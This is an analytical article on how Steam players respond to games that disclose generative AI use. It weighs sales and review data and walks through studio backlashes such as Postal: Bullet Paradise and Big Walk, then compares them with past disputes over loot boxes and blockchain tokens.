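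Players' answers suggest that the AI label is not the only cause of the 53% difference. In the survey reported by Carless, 8% of Steam users refused to consider games with an AI disclosure, and 31% viewed buying them negatively. Even if all of the 31% bought none of these games, the direct loss would be well below 53%.

However, a few early objectors could lose a developer more sales than just their own. In a working paper from the University of Warwick, Di Lizia found that Steam reviewers influence one another, so negativity compounds and widens the gap between low-rated and high-rated games. Di Lizia also estimates that a 1% higher rating is worth as much to buyers as a $2.50 price cut. That estimate can't hold for large rating differences between cheap games, since a four-point gap would then be worth $10, about the average price of a paid game that discloses AI use.

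### Other evidence on sales

The larger census by fragwyz found a pattern similar to the one in Game Oracle's analysis. Among games released in the same month, those with an AI label were only about 55% as likely to reach 100 reviews as those without one. That ratio had not improved in two years. Comparing games from the same month accounts for the extra time older games have had to collect reviews, but not for differences in budget, experience or genre. The census also covers many of the same releases as Burton's analysis, so the similar results are not independent confirmation.

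Kano's more recent report, *Steamでは「AI使用開示作品」の売上が低い傾向あり* (2026), also used review counts to estimate how disclosure affects sales. Kano writes that games disclosing AI use tend to sell less, but questions whether disclosure is the cause. The headline suggests that many of these games may have been headed for poor sales from the start.

Commercial failure is normal for all kinds of games on Steam. fragwyz estimates that the top 1% of games earn about 94% of the revenue and the top ten alone about 62%. About 28% of games have no reviews, and the median game with at least one review makes around $300. GamesRadar+'s *Steam study of over 53,000 games* quotes in its headline that almost none of the AI-labelled games make money, but leaves out the reason given in the same sentence, that almost no games do.

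AI-labelled games still earn a lot of money in total. Madanamootoo and Alla cite an estimate by Ichiro Lambe that they had grossed about $660 million on Steam. In fragwyz's data, their share of sales rose from 3–6% in 2024 to 10–27% in late 2025 and 2026. That is below their share of new releases, which was about a third by mid-2026. Their share of sales fluctuates because it depends heavily on a few hits. In a typical quarter, the two highest-earning AI-labelled games brought in 45–79% of the revenue from all such games.

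*Arc Raiders*, which Bloomberg Law called a "surprise smash hit", is the clearest example of a successful game that people also criticised for using AI. PC Gamer also cites *The Finals*, the same studio's earlier shooter, and *Crimson Desert*, which sold millions of copies in 2026 despite a dispute over AI-made placeholders.

These games show that a game can use AI and still sell extremely well. They don't show whether AI use lost them sales, because nobody knows how many copies *Arc Raiders* would have sold with actors reading every line. High sales don't prove that players don't care, since a game that sold ten million copies might have sold eleven million without the dispute.

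Hits are also unusual in how they use AI. The synthetic voices in *Arc Raiders* were a small part of an expensive and polished game. *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* won many awards, but its AI-made textures were in the released game for only five days. A developer can't learn much from either example about how a game with AI-generated art throughout would sell.

Promising demos can also attract attention before release despite an AI disclosure. At one Steam Next Fest, six of the 25 demos that players were adding to their wishlists fastest had one, according to Naavik's *Steam Next Fest's AI Problems*. That is a much lower share than among new Steam releases in late 2026. Adding a game to a wishlist is also free, so the figure is weak evidence of eventual sales.

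### What disclosure itself causes

Researchers would have to compare the same game's sales and reviews with and without a disclosure to measure the label's effect. Existing studies compare different games. A game that discloses AI use may do worse because its developer had less money or experience, because the AI content is bad, because players dislike AI however good the result is, or because the label put them off before they looked further. Only the last of these causes would disappear if Valve removed the label.

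Undisclosed AI use makes the comparison harder. Burton assumed that developers follow Valve's disclosure rule, but some don't, and their games are counted as made without AI. If using AI reduces sales, these games lower the average for the group counted as AI-free and make the gap look smaller than it is. The label also covers both light and heavy use of AI, so an average across all labelled games could hide the fact that some lost many sales and others lost none.

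The AI label itself may not cause most of the difference in ratings. In Madanamootoo and Alla's sample, games that came out before Steam had an AI disclosure and added the label later had a median rating of 84.6%, close to the 85.9% of recent games with a label. At least some reviewers of the older games never saw the label, so if it caused most of the difference, these games should have been rated noticeably higher than the recent ones. This evidence is weak because the two groups differ in age and popularity, and the paper doesn't separate reviews written before and after the label appeared.

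A stronger test could use the higher-earning games that fragwyz found had added the label after release. Researchers could compare each game's sales and reviews in the weeks before and after the label appeared, using similar games whose store pages did not change as a control. The game would be nearly the same in both periods, so a sudden drop would be good evidence that the label caused it.

Such a study would have to leave out games whose developers added the label because players had already found AI content, since the accusations could have reduced sales on their own. It would also miss the launch period, when most games sell best and a label could reduce sales the most. To cover that period, Valve could show the disclosure prominently to some randomly chosen customers and less prominently to others, then compare how many in each group bought the game.

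## How backlashes unfold, and when they fade

A game's Steam reviews can recover within days of a dispute over generative AI. In November 2026 the developer of the co-operative puzzle game *Big Walk* admitted using chatbots to help with some of its code. Players posted negative reviews, but the score was already rising again two days later. Such a recovery doesn't show that players have accepted AI, and many of them may be just as angry about the next game.

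Studios have responded to these disputes by cancelling the game, apologising and replacing the assets, defending their choices, or saying as little as possible. Some do several of these in turn, and a studio that starts with a firm denial may apologise within a week.

### Cancelling the game

On 3 December 2025 the publisher Running With Scissors announced *Postal: Bullet Paradise*, a spin-off from its provocative *Postal* series. An outside studio, Goonswarm Games, was developing it. People who watched the trailer accused the studio of using generative AI, and the publisher cancelled the game two days after announcing it.

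Goonswarm at first denied using AI in the trailer or the game. It said it had shared layered image files and unfinished work as proof, and that people were mistaking ordinary rough spots for signs of AI. Its publisher, Running With Scissors, also defended the studio at first and criticised the accusers, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Postal game developer shuts down after its project was cancelled*. It then said that the accusations had "caused extreme damage to our brand", as quoted in PCGamesN's *New Postal spinoff axed immediately as publisher is "overwhelmed" by gen-AI backlash* (2025), and that it no longer trusted the developer.

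On 5 December Goonswarm announced that it was closing, and still insisted that people had "mistakenly accused" it. A day later it said in another statement, reported by Push Square (2025), that an internal review had found that the community's concerns were valid and that the studio's promotional art contained AI-generated material. Goonswarm apologised for reacting defensively and promised to replace the disputed art in all its projects with work by human artists, as far as its remaining money allowed.

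The accusers were therefore right about some of the pictures. But the admission covered only promotional art and doesn't show whether the game itself contained AI-made assets. Some of the other evidence was poor. One Push Square reader mocked the trailer for showing the word "INCIDENTRWS" on a television screen, but RWS are the publisher's initials, so someone may have left out a space. Goonswarm's layered files were poor evidence too. Artists often use such files to clear themselves, but a genuine file for one picture doesn't prove that another was made without AI.

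Cancelling the game left players with nothing to buy or review, but the press kept covering it. Almost two months later, Newser's *AI Infiltrates Video Games, and Gamers Aren't Having It* (2026), a summary of a Washington Post report, still used *Postal* as its first example of players forcing a studio to back down. By then Goonswarm was blaming its closure on accusations, threats and harassment that had ruined six years of work. The publisher still had its series and other games in development. Some of Push Square's readers celebrated a victory over AI, while another said it would be ironic if developers lost their jobs over it.

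### Apologising and replacing the assets

Panache Digital Games, the studio of *Assassin's Creed* creator Patrice Désilets, had an easier way to respond to criticism. In June 2026 it unveiled *1666: Amsterdam*, an action-adventure game about witches, and put a short free demo on Steam. Players noticed that some of the paintings in the demo were AI-generated. Gerblick (2026) reports in *1666 Amsterdam dev apologizes for AI in prologue demo* that by 10 June the studio had apologised for the "oversight" and promised that the full game would contain no AI-generated assets.

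Two months later, when journalists tried the game at a preview event, Désilets apologised again and said all the paintings were now "real ones", according to GamesRadar+'s *With gen AI assets cut from Assassin's Creed creator's new game demo*. The small team had used AI two or three years earlier because it could produce 75 variations of a picture in seconds, and after a while, he said, "we didn't even realize it was AI anymore".

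This account of how placeholders reach players is believable, because the people checking a game have looked at the same temporary pictures for years, while players see them for the first time. Désilets also widened the studio's promise from no AI-generated assets to no use of AI "anywhere in the game". Taken literally, that also covers code, although he was talking about paintings.

The record is longer for *Hotel Barcelona*, an action game by the Japanese designers Suda51 and Swery65. Critics and players were already lukewarm about it when people found AI-generated pictures and sound in its later sections. The publisher, CULT Games, quickly apologised. In March 2026 the developer released a large update that changed everything from enemies to basic movement and gave players five free costumes. On 8 June, Swery65 announced that the game's Steam rating had risen from "Mixed" (roughly 40%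 to 69% positive reviews) to "Mostly Positive" (which starts at 70%).

Removing the AI assets may have helped, but Swery65 mainly credited the March update, according to PC Gamer's *The curse of MIXED is broken*. The update also improved parts of the game unrelated to AI, so the rating alone is not enough to separate the two effects.

Recreate Games had to apologise although nobody had found AI content in its game. On 13 May 2026 the Chinese studio announced a $75,000 contest for short films about its multiplayer brawler *Party Animals*. Entries had to be "original works", but entrants had to use generative AI as "the core creative tool". Within a day, the game's Steam rating fell from "Very Positive" to "Mostly Negative". One reviewer who had played for more than 370 hours called the contest "an affront to creating games".

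The studio said it had wanted to make filmmaking easier and had not meant to disrespect people who work by hand. It then let players vote on whether to cancel the contest, ban AI from it, or add a separate category for handmade films. When Notebookcheck published *Party Animals hit with Steam review bombing as AI slop*, less than a week after the announcement, the vote was still open and the rating had recovered to "Mixed". The game was no worse than before the contest, but players were using its reviews to put pressure on the studio, so a fall in ratings like this is a poor measure of how much they enjoyed playing.

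In September 2026, viewers suspected that Level-5, the Japanese studio behind *Professor Layton* and *Yo-kai Watch*, had used AI in a livestream presenting its new games, partly because background details were inconsistent. On 12 September the studio's head, Akihiro Hino, confirmed that it had and apologised to people who had felt uncomfortable. He defended the decision by saying that the studio had wanted a more spectacular show, and said it would learn from the reaction.

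But Hino did not promise to stop using AI. According to GamesRadar+'s *I deeply apologize*, which relied on machine translations of his post, he said Level-5 uses AI to work faster, for example to convert drawings into the polygons that make up 3D models. He also said no AI-generated data goes into the studio's released games. These two statements are hard to reconcile unless artists later rebuild the models or the studio counts a converted drawing as its own work. Fans commenting on his post were still unhappy that the studio had used AI at all.

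An apology works best when it comes with a remedy that players can check. Anyone can look at the new paintings in *1666: Amsterdam* or hear an actor's new recordings in *Arc Raiders*. Level-5's show was already over, so the studio could only make a promise about its next one.

### Defending the decision

More than 100,000 people had added *Vapor World: Over the Mind*, a side-scrolling action platformer by ALIVE Inc., to their Steam wishlists. The game came out in early access on 18 August 2026 with AI-generated voices and cutscenes, and a day later only 25% of its reviews were positive. The developer had disclosed its use of AI and said the team reviewed all of the results, but players complained that the AI was obvious and ruined the experience.

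Director Young Kim responded in a post quoted by GamesRadar+'s *After 25% positive Steam reviews, Soulslike dev realizes people hate AI slop*. Kim argued that AI could reach "a level of expression our existing resources could not" and would let the team concentrate on the game itself. But Kim also accepted that seeing a lack of effort on screen was "a fair reading", and admitted underestimating the reaction.

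The explanation is a reasonable account of why a small studio might try AI, but a weak defence of the cutscenes, because a studio that can't afford elaborate cutscenes can make simple ones or leave them out. Reviews of AI-labelled games rarely mention AI, but many of this game's reviews did, so the AI content probably did real damage. It is unclear how much, because the game had no earlier reviews to compare with.

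A studio that used no AI has a simpler defence but may struggle to prove it. When people accused Positive Concept Games of using AI to make *Shrine's Legacy*, the studio called the accusation misinformation. Some users demanded proof that the team had made the game by hand, so the studio posted pictures of its development code, according to VICE's *Steam reviews have a serious AI problem that needs to be fixed*. Many others said the studio shouldn't have to prove anything to people who had offered no evidence.

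Goonswarm also began with a firm denial and offered its working files. Its later admission makes it harder for honest studios to be believed, because players now have a well-known example of a false denial. Pictures of code are also weak evidence that a studio avoided AI, since AI can write code too. But they do show that a team has a real project, which may persuade people who suspected that a game was thrown together.

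### Saying as little as possible

Throughout its *Call of Duty* disputes, Activision has acknowledged using AI tools in general but never said whether it used them to make a particular image. It avoided an embarrassing admission each time, but gave suspicious players no reason to stop looking for AI-made images. SNK likewise never confirmed or denied using AI in its *Fatal Fury* trailer.

Silence may still work more often than these examples suggest. A complaint that the studio ignores can disappear in a comment thread before any journalist sees it, as nearly happened with *The Alters*. Press reports therefore overrepresent cases in which silence failed.

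### *Big Walk* and ten lines of code

The most surprising dispute of autumn 2026 was about code. House House, the Australian studio that made *Untitled Goose Game*, released *Big Walk* on 4 August. In the game, friends explore an island and solve puzzles together. A day after release, 964 of its 1,120 Steam reviews (86.1%) were positive, according to Vaporlens' *Big Walk Review Summary* (2026).

Nineteen jurors of the Independent Games Festival, which gives some of the best-known awards for small games, said in an open letter on 9 November that they would not vote for any game that used generative AI "in any capacity", including for code. Their reasons included harm to workers and the environment, and the training of models on people's work without consent. They argued that programming deserves the same treatment as other creative work, and asked the festival to exclude games with AI-generated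 work in future years. They did not name *Big Walk*, and they did not speak for the whole jury.

House House had already described its use of AI in its festival entry. On 10 November it published a similar statement on its website (Kerr, 2026, *Big Walk developer House House apologises for generative AI usage*). The studio had used chatbots late in development, mostly to research problems in code written by other companies, and had sometimes copied and modified snippets from the answers. By its own estimate, "well under 0.1%" of the game's code had anything to do with AI, and it had used AI for nothing else.

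The statement gave the example of a bug that made the game run 50% slower for about 20 seconds around sunrise and sunset. House House wanted Unity, the game's engine, to ignore shadows from objects too far from the camera. But Unity's rendering code measured distance along the direction the camera was facing, so objects behind the player could still cast shadows from well beyond the limit. The developers read through the code, consulted a Unity engineer and tried several approaches that failed. A chatbot then suggested one that worked after they substantially revised it. The fix took about ten lines, according to *A chatbot helped fix ten lines of an indie game*, in the newsletter Popular AI (2026).

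GamesRadar+'s *Big Walk devs admit to gen AI use* reported that refund requests and negative reviews followed the same day. House House apologised to people whose standards it had failed to meet and promised a fuller internal policy on AI. It hadn't disclosed its AI use on Steam because, as it correctly noted, Valve doesn't ask about chatbot help with programming.

Other developers defended the studio more strongly than it defended itself. Cliff Bleszinski, lead designer of the original *Gears of War* trilogy, wrote on 11 November that critics "need to get over themselves". He argued that many if not all developers use AI and that reactions like this stop them from admitting it. He was probably exaggerating the number, since only a minority of the professionals in GDC's January survey used AI for code, though that share may have grown since. His point about admissions is better, because House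 House volunteered information that players could hardly have discovered and got refund requests and bad reviews in response.

By 12 November the game's Steam reviews were recovering, according to GamesRadar+'s *Ex-Gears of War lead says Big Walk AI critics*. Press attention lasted longer. Marshall (*How Big Walk inspired a new wave of debate on genAI*, 2026) described a Game of the Year contender that had unexpectedly become the centre of an argument, and Popular AI was still examining the case on 1 December. The festival had not publicly disqualified the game by 28 November, but the pledge could still hurt its chances because only about seven to ten jurors choose the finalists in each category.

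*Big Walk* doesn't fit the usual pattern of disputes about AI-written code. The fix worked, and nobody outside the studio had to review it. People played the game for three months without objecting to the code because they didn't know an AI had helped with it. This is good evidence that code escapes criticism partly because players don't see it. The case also suggests that public campaigns matter, since the anger followed a letter in which respected people in the industry explicitly counted programming as creative work.

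The dispute is also weak evidence that players object less to AI-written code than to AI art. The reviews began to recover quickly, as they might if most players didn't mind. But the AI had contributed very little, the studio apologised at once, and people already loved the game. A studio that had let AI write half its code might have had a much harder time.

### What a recovery in reviews means

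The cases differ in how long anyone followed them and in what the studio did besides responding to complaints about AI:

| Game or event | Studio's response | Last reported result |
|---|---|---|
| *Postal: Bullet Paradise* | Publisher cancelled it | Developer announced its closure two days after the reveal |
| *1666: Amsterdam* | Apology, new paintings | Still a topic for journalists after two months |
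| *Hotel Barcelona* | Apology, assets removed, game overhauled | "Mostly Positive" three months after the overhaul |
| *Party Animals* contest | Apology, players' vote | From "Mostly Negative" to "Mixed" within a week |
| Level-5 livestream | Apology and partial defence | Fans still unhappy two days later |
| *Vapor World* | Partial defence | 25% positive one day after release |
| *Big Walk* | Apology and detailed explanation | Reviews recovering after two days |

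A game's Steam rating can recover even if its critics haven't changed their minds. Steam shows one rating for all of a game's reviews and another for those of the last 30 days, so a burst of angry reviews drops out of the recent rating after a month. Valve can also exclude a burst from the rating if it judges the reviews off-topic.

Without such changes, the overall rating recovers slowly. Suppose that 500 people had voted *Big Walk* down when it had 964 positive reviews out of 1,120. Its recommendation rate would have fallen from 86.1% to 964 / 1,620, or about 60%. If *x* new reviews then arrived at the old rate, the game would return to 80% when:

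(964 + 0.861*x*) / (1,620 + *x*) = 0.8

So *x* is roughly 5,500, or eleven ordinary reviews for each protest vote. A recovery within two days is therefore more likely to come from fans defending the game with positive reviews, or from critics changing their votes, than from the normal flow of reviews. Those fans may never have objected to AI.

Ratings also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. *Crimson Desert* started at "Mixed" and reached about 73% positive from more than 12,000 reviews, despite the dispute over its AI-made placeholders. Some reviewers said they had changed their votes after playing more, according to Tech4Gamers' *Crimson Desert Reviews Improve To “Mostly Positive” On Steam*. When a game is good, people have something besides AI to talk about. PC Gamer felt that discussion of the new *Crazy Taxi* had focused more on the developer's use of AI than on anything in the game.

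Player numbers would be an even worse guide than reviews, since most games lose players in the months after release whether or not anyone is angry. Press attention is unreliable too, because a news site may drop a subject that readers are tired of hearing about but still care about.

### How earlier disputes ended

Players have fought several other changes to games, with very different results. A reader commenting on the *Postal* cancellation compared AI to microtransactions, the small in-game purchases that players once resisted and that are now almost everywhere. That resistance goes back to April 2006, when Bethesda began selling horse armour in *The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion* for about $2.50. The armour was mostly decorative, and players ridiculed it.

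Bethesda soon sold larger add-ons with new quests and places to explore, which players liked much better. Other publishers also sold extra content, and a new generation of players grew up with it. Better add-ons and habit had ended the dispute by 2025, when Bethesda released a remastered *Oblivion* and included new horse armour in the more expensive edition. Players could also ignore an add-on they didn't want, which they can't do with a picture that is part of the game.

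Loot boxes, which players buy without knowing what is inside, led to a more serious conflict. In November 2017 Electronic Arts suspended purchases in *Star Wars Battlefront II* just before its official release, after players objected that people could pay for an advantage. Purchases returned the next year, but only for items that changed a character's appearance. In 2018 Belgium's gambling regulator ruled that paid loot boxes in several games broke the law, and the organisation that rates games in North America later added a label for purchases with random contents. Concessions and rules reduced the conflict, but loot boxes are still common in sports and mobile games, and many players still dislike them.

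Large publishers mostly abandoned plans to sell game items as blockchain tokens that players could own and trade. In December 2021 the developers of *S.T.A.L.K.E.R. 2* announced such tokens and canceled them almost immediately because of the reaction. A month later the voice actor Troy Baker announced a partnership with a company that sold AI-cloned voices as tokens. The company admitted the same day that it had taken voice clips from someone else's free AI service, and Baker ended the partnership after 17 days. Token prices collapsed during 2022, which removed much of the financial incentive to sell them.

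The public argument over blockchain games faded because publishers had withdrawn. Players had not changed their minds, and Quantic Foundry's respondents were still overwhelmingly negative about the games in 2024.

Procedural generation is the most hopeful comparison for developers who use AI. *No Man's Sky* recovered its reputation through years of free improvements, and Bazzaz and Cooper argue that this also helped the reputation of procedural generation. They argue that the technique became more widely accepted because it became part of play. They cite a survey by Cook in which players and developers most often associated procedural generation with the words "random", "roguelike", "infinite" and "replayability". All four words describe what a game is like to play rather than how cheaply the developer made it.

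The *No Man's Sky* case may be less of a turnaround than it appears. *Minecraft* also builds its worlds procedurally, and it was hugely popular before and after the troubled launch of *No Man's Sky* in 2016. Players were mainly disappointed that one game fell short of what they had been promised. They did not generally believe that procedural generation was wrong in itself, so a better game could satisfy them. A better game would do less to satisfy players who object to AI because it replaces artists.

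| Dispute | What quietened it | What happened to the practice |
|---|---|---|
| Paid add-ons | Better add-ons and habit | Became normal |
| Loot boxes | Concessions and some regulation | Survived with limits |
| Blockchain tokens | Withdrawal and falling prices | Became rare at large publishers |
| Procedural generation | Better products | Became expected in some genres |

Studios are unlikely to abandon AI as they did blockchain tokens. A token scheme needed players to buy the tokens, while AI can save a studio money even if no player wants it. Studios can also keep using it where players can't see it. Newser reports experts' view that players have more influence than many consumer groups, having won a new ending for *Mass Effect 3* and a redesigned hero for the *Sonic the Hedgehog* film. But in each of those cases, the company only had to change one product once. The same report cites industry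 veterans who say that major studios already use AI behind the scenes and are unlikely to give it up.

Different uses of AI may therefore follow different precedents. AI characters that players can talk to resemble procedural generation, because they could become a reason to play. AI-made posters and textures offer no such reason, so players would accept them only by getting used to them, as they did with add-ons. Rules could also affect acceptance, as they did with loot boxes, and Steam already has a mild rule requiring disclosure.

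### Whether opposition to AI is fading

People may have forgotten or forgiven one dispute by the time the next begins. To tell whether opposition to generative AI in games is fading, one has to check whether reactions to similar uses are weakening across many games. The disputes over *Party Animals*, *Vapor World*, Level-5 and *Big Walk* all came after a Push Square reader predicted in December 2025 that hating AI would be "yesterday's news" within a few months.

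Companies also still act as if players care. In June 2026, a lead developer of the monster-collecting game *Palworld* said that his studio, Pocketpair, avoids AI because "gamers don't want it" and its artists like doing the work themselves (Wood, 2026, *Gamers don't want it*). Grayson's list of studios that refuse to use AI was still growing in November. These are signs of what developers believe about players, and studios may also find that belief useful for advertising.

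The survey results conflict on whether attitudes are hardening or softening, and in fragwyz's census, games with an AI label were not catching up with the rest. None of these sources followed the same people from one year to the next. Both 2026 studies of Steam reviews call for research over time. Single cases can't replace that research, because they involve games that journalists found interesting, and the record of most cases ends within days or weeks.

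A drop in complaints would be ambiguous even if someone measured it carefully. Players might know that a game contains AI-made art and mind less than before, which would be real fading. Or they might dislike it as much as ever but no longer recognise it, because image models make fewer mistakes and half of new Steam games carry a label that is easy to skim past. Several measures could help tell these apart:

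| Measure | If opposition fades | If players stop noticing |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints about AI in reviews | Fewer | Fewer |
| Answers to direct questions about AI art | Milder | About the same |
| Reaction when someone reveals hidden AI use | Weaker | As strong as before |
| Reaction to the same picture with and without an AI label | Difference shrinks | Difference remains |

Some players of *Big Walk* objected to its AI-assisted code as soon as they learned about it. They hadn't noticed it before, so a count of complaints from August to November, when the game's reviews were good, would have wrongly suggested that players accepted it. Désilets' team shows that familiarity alone can also make people stop noticing, even when they know that a picture is AI-made. If the same happens to players who see AI art in many games, their dislike may weaken without anyone persuading them that it was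 mistaken.

The clearest test would be to have the same players rate pictures, voices and code every six months, showing the AI label to a random half of them. If the difference between the two halves' ratings shrank, that would mean knowing about AI bothered people less. The researchers would also need to keep surveying players who gave up on new games because of AI, since losing them would make players as a whole look more tolerant than they are.
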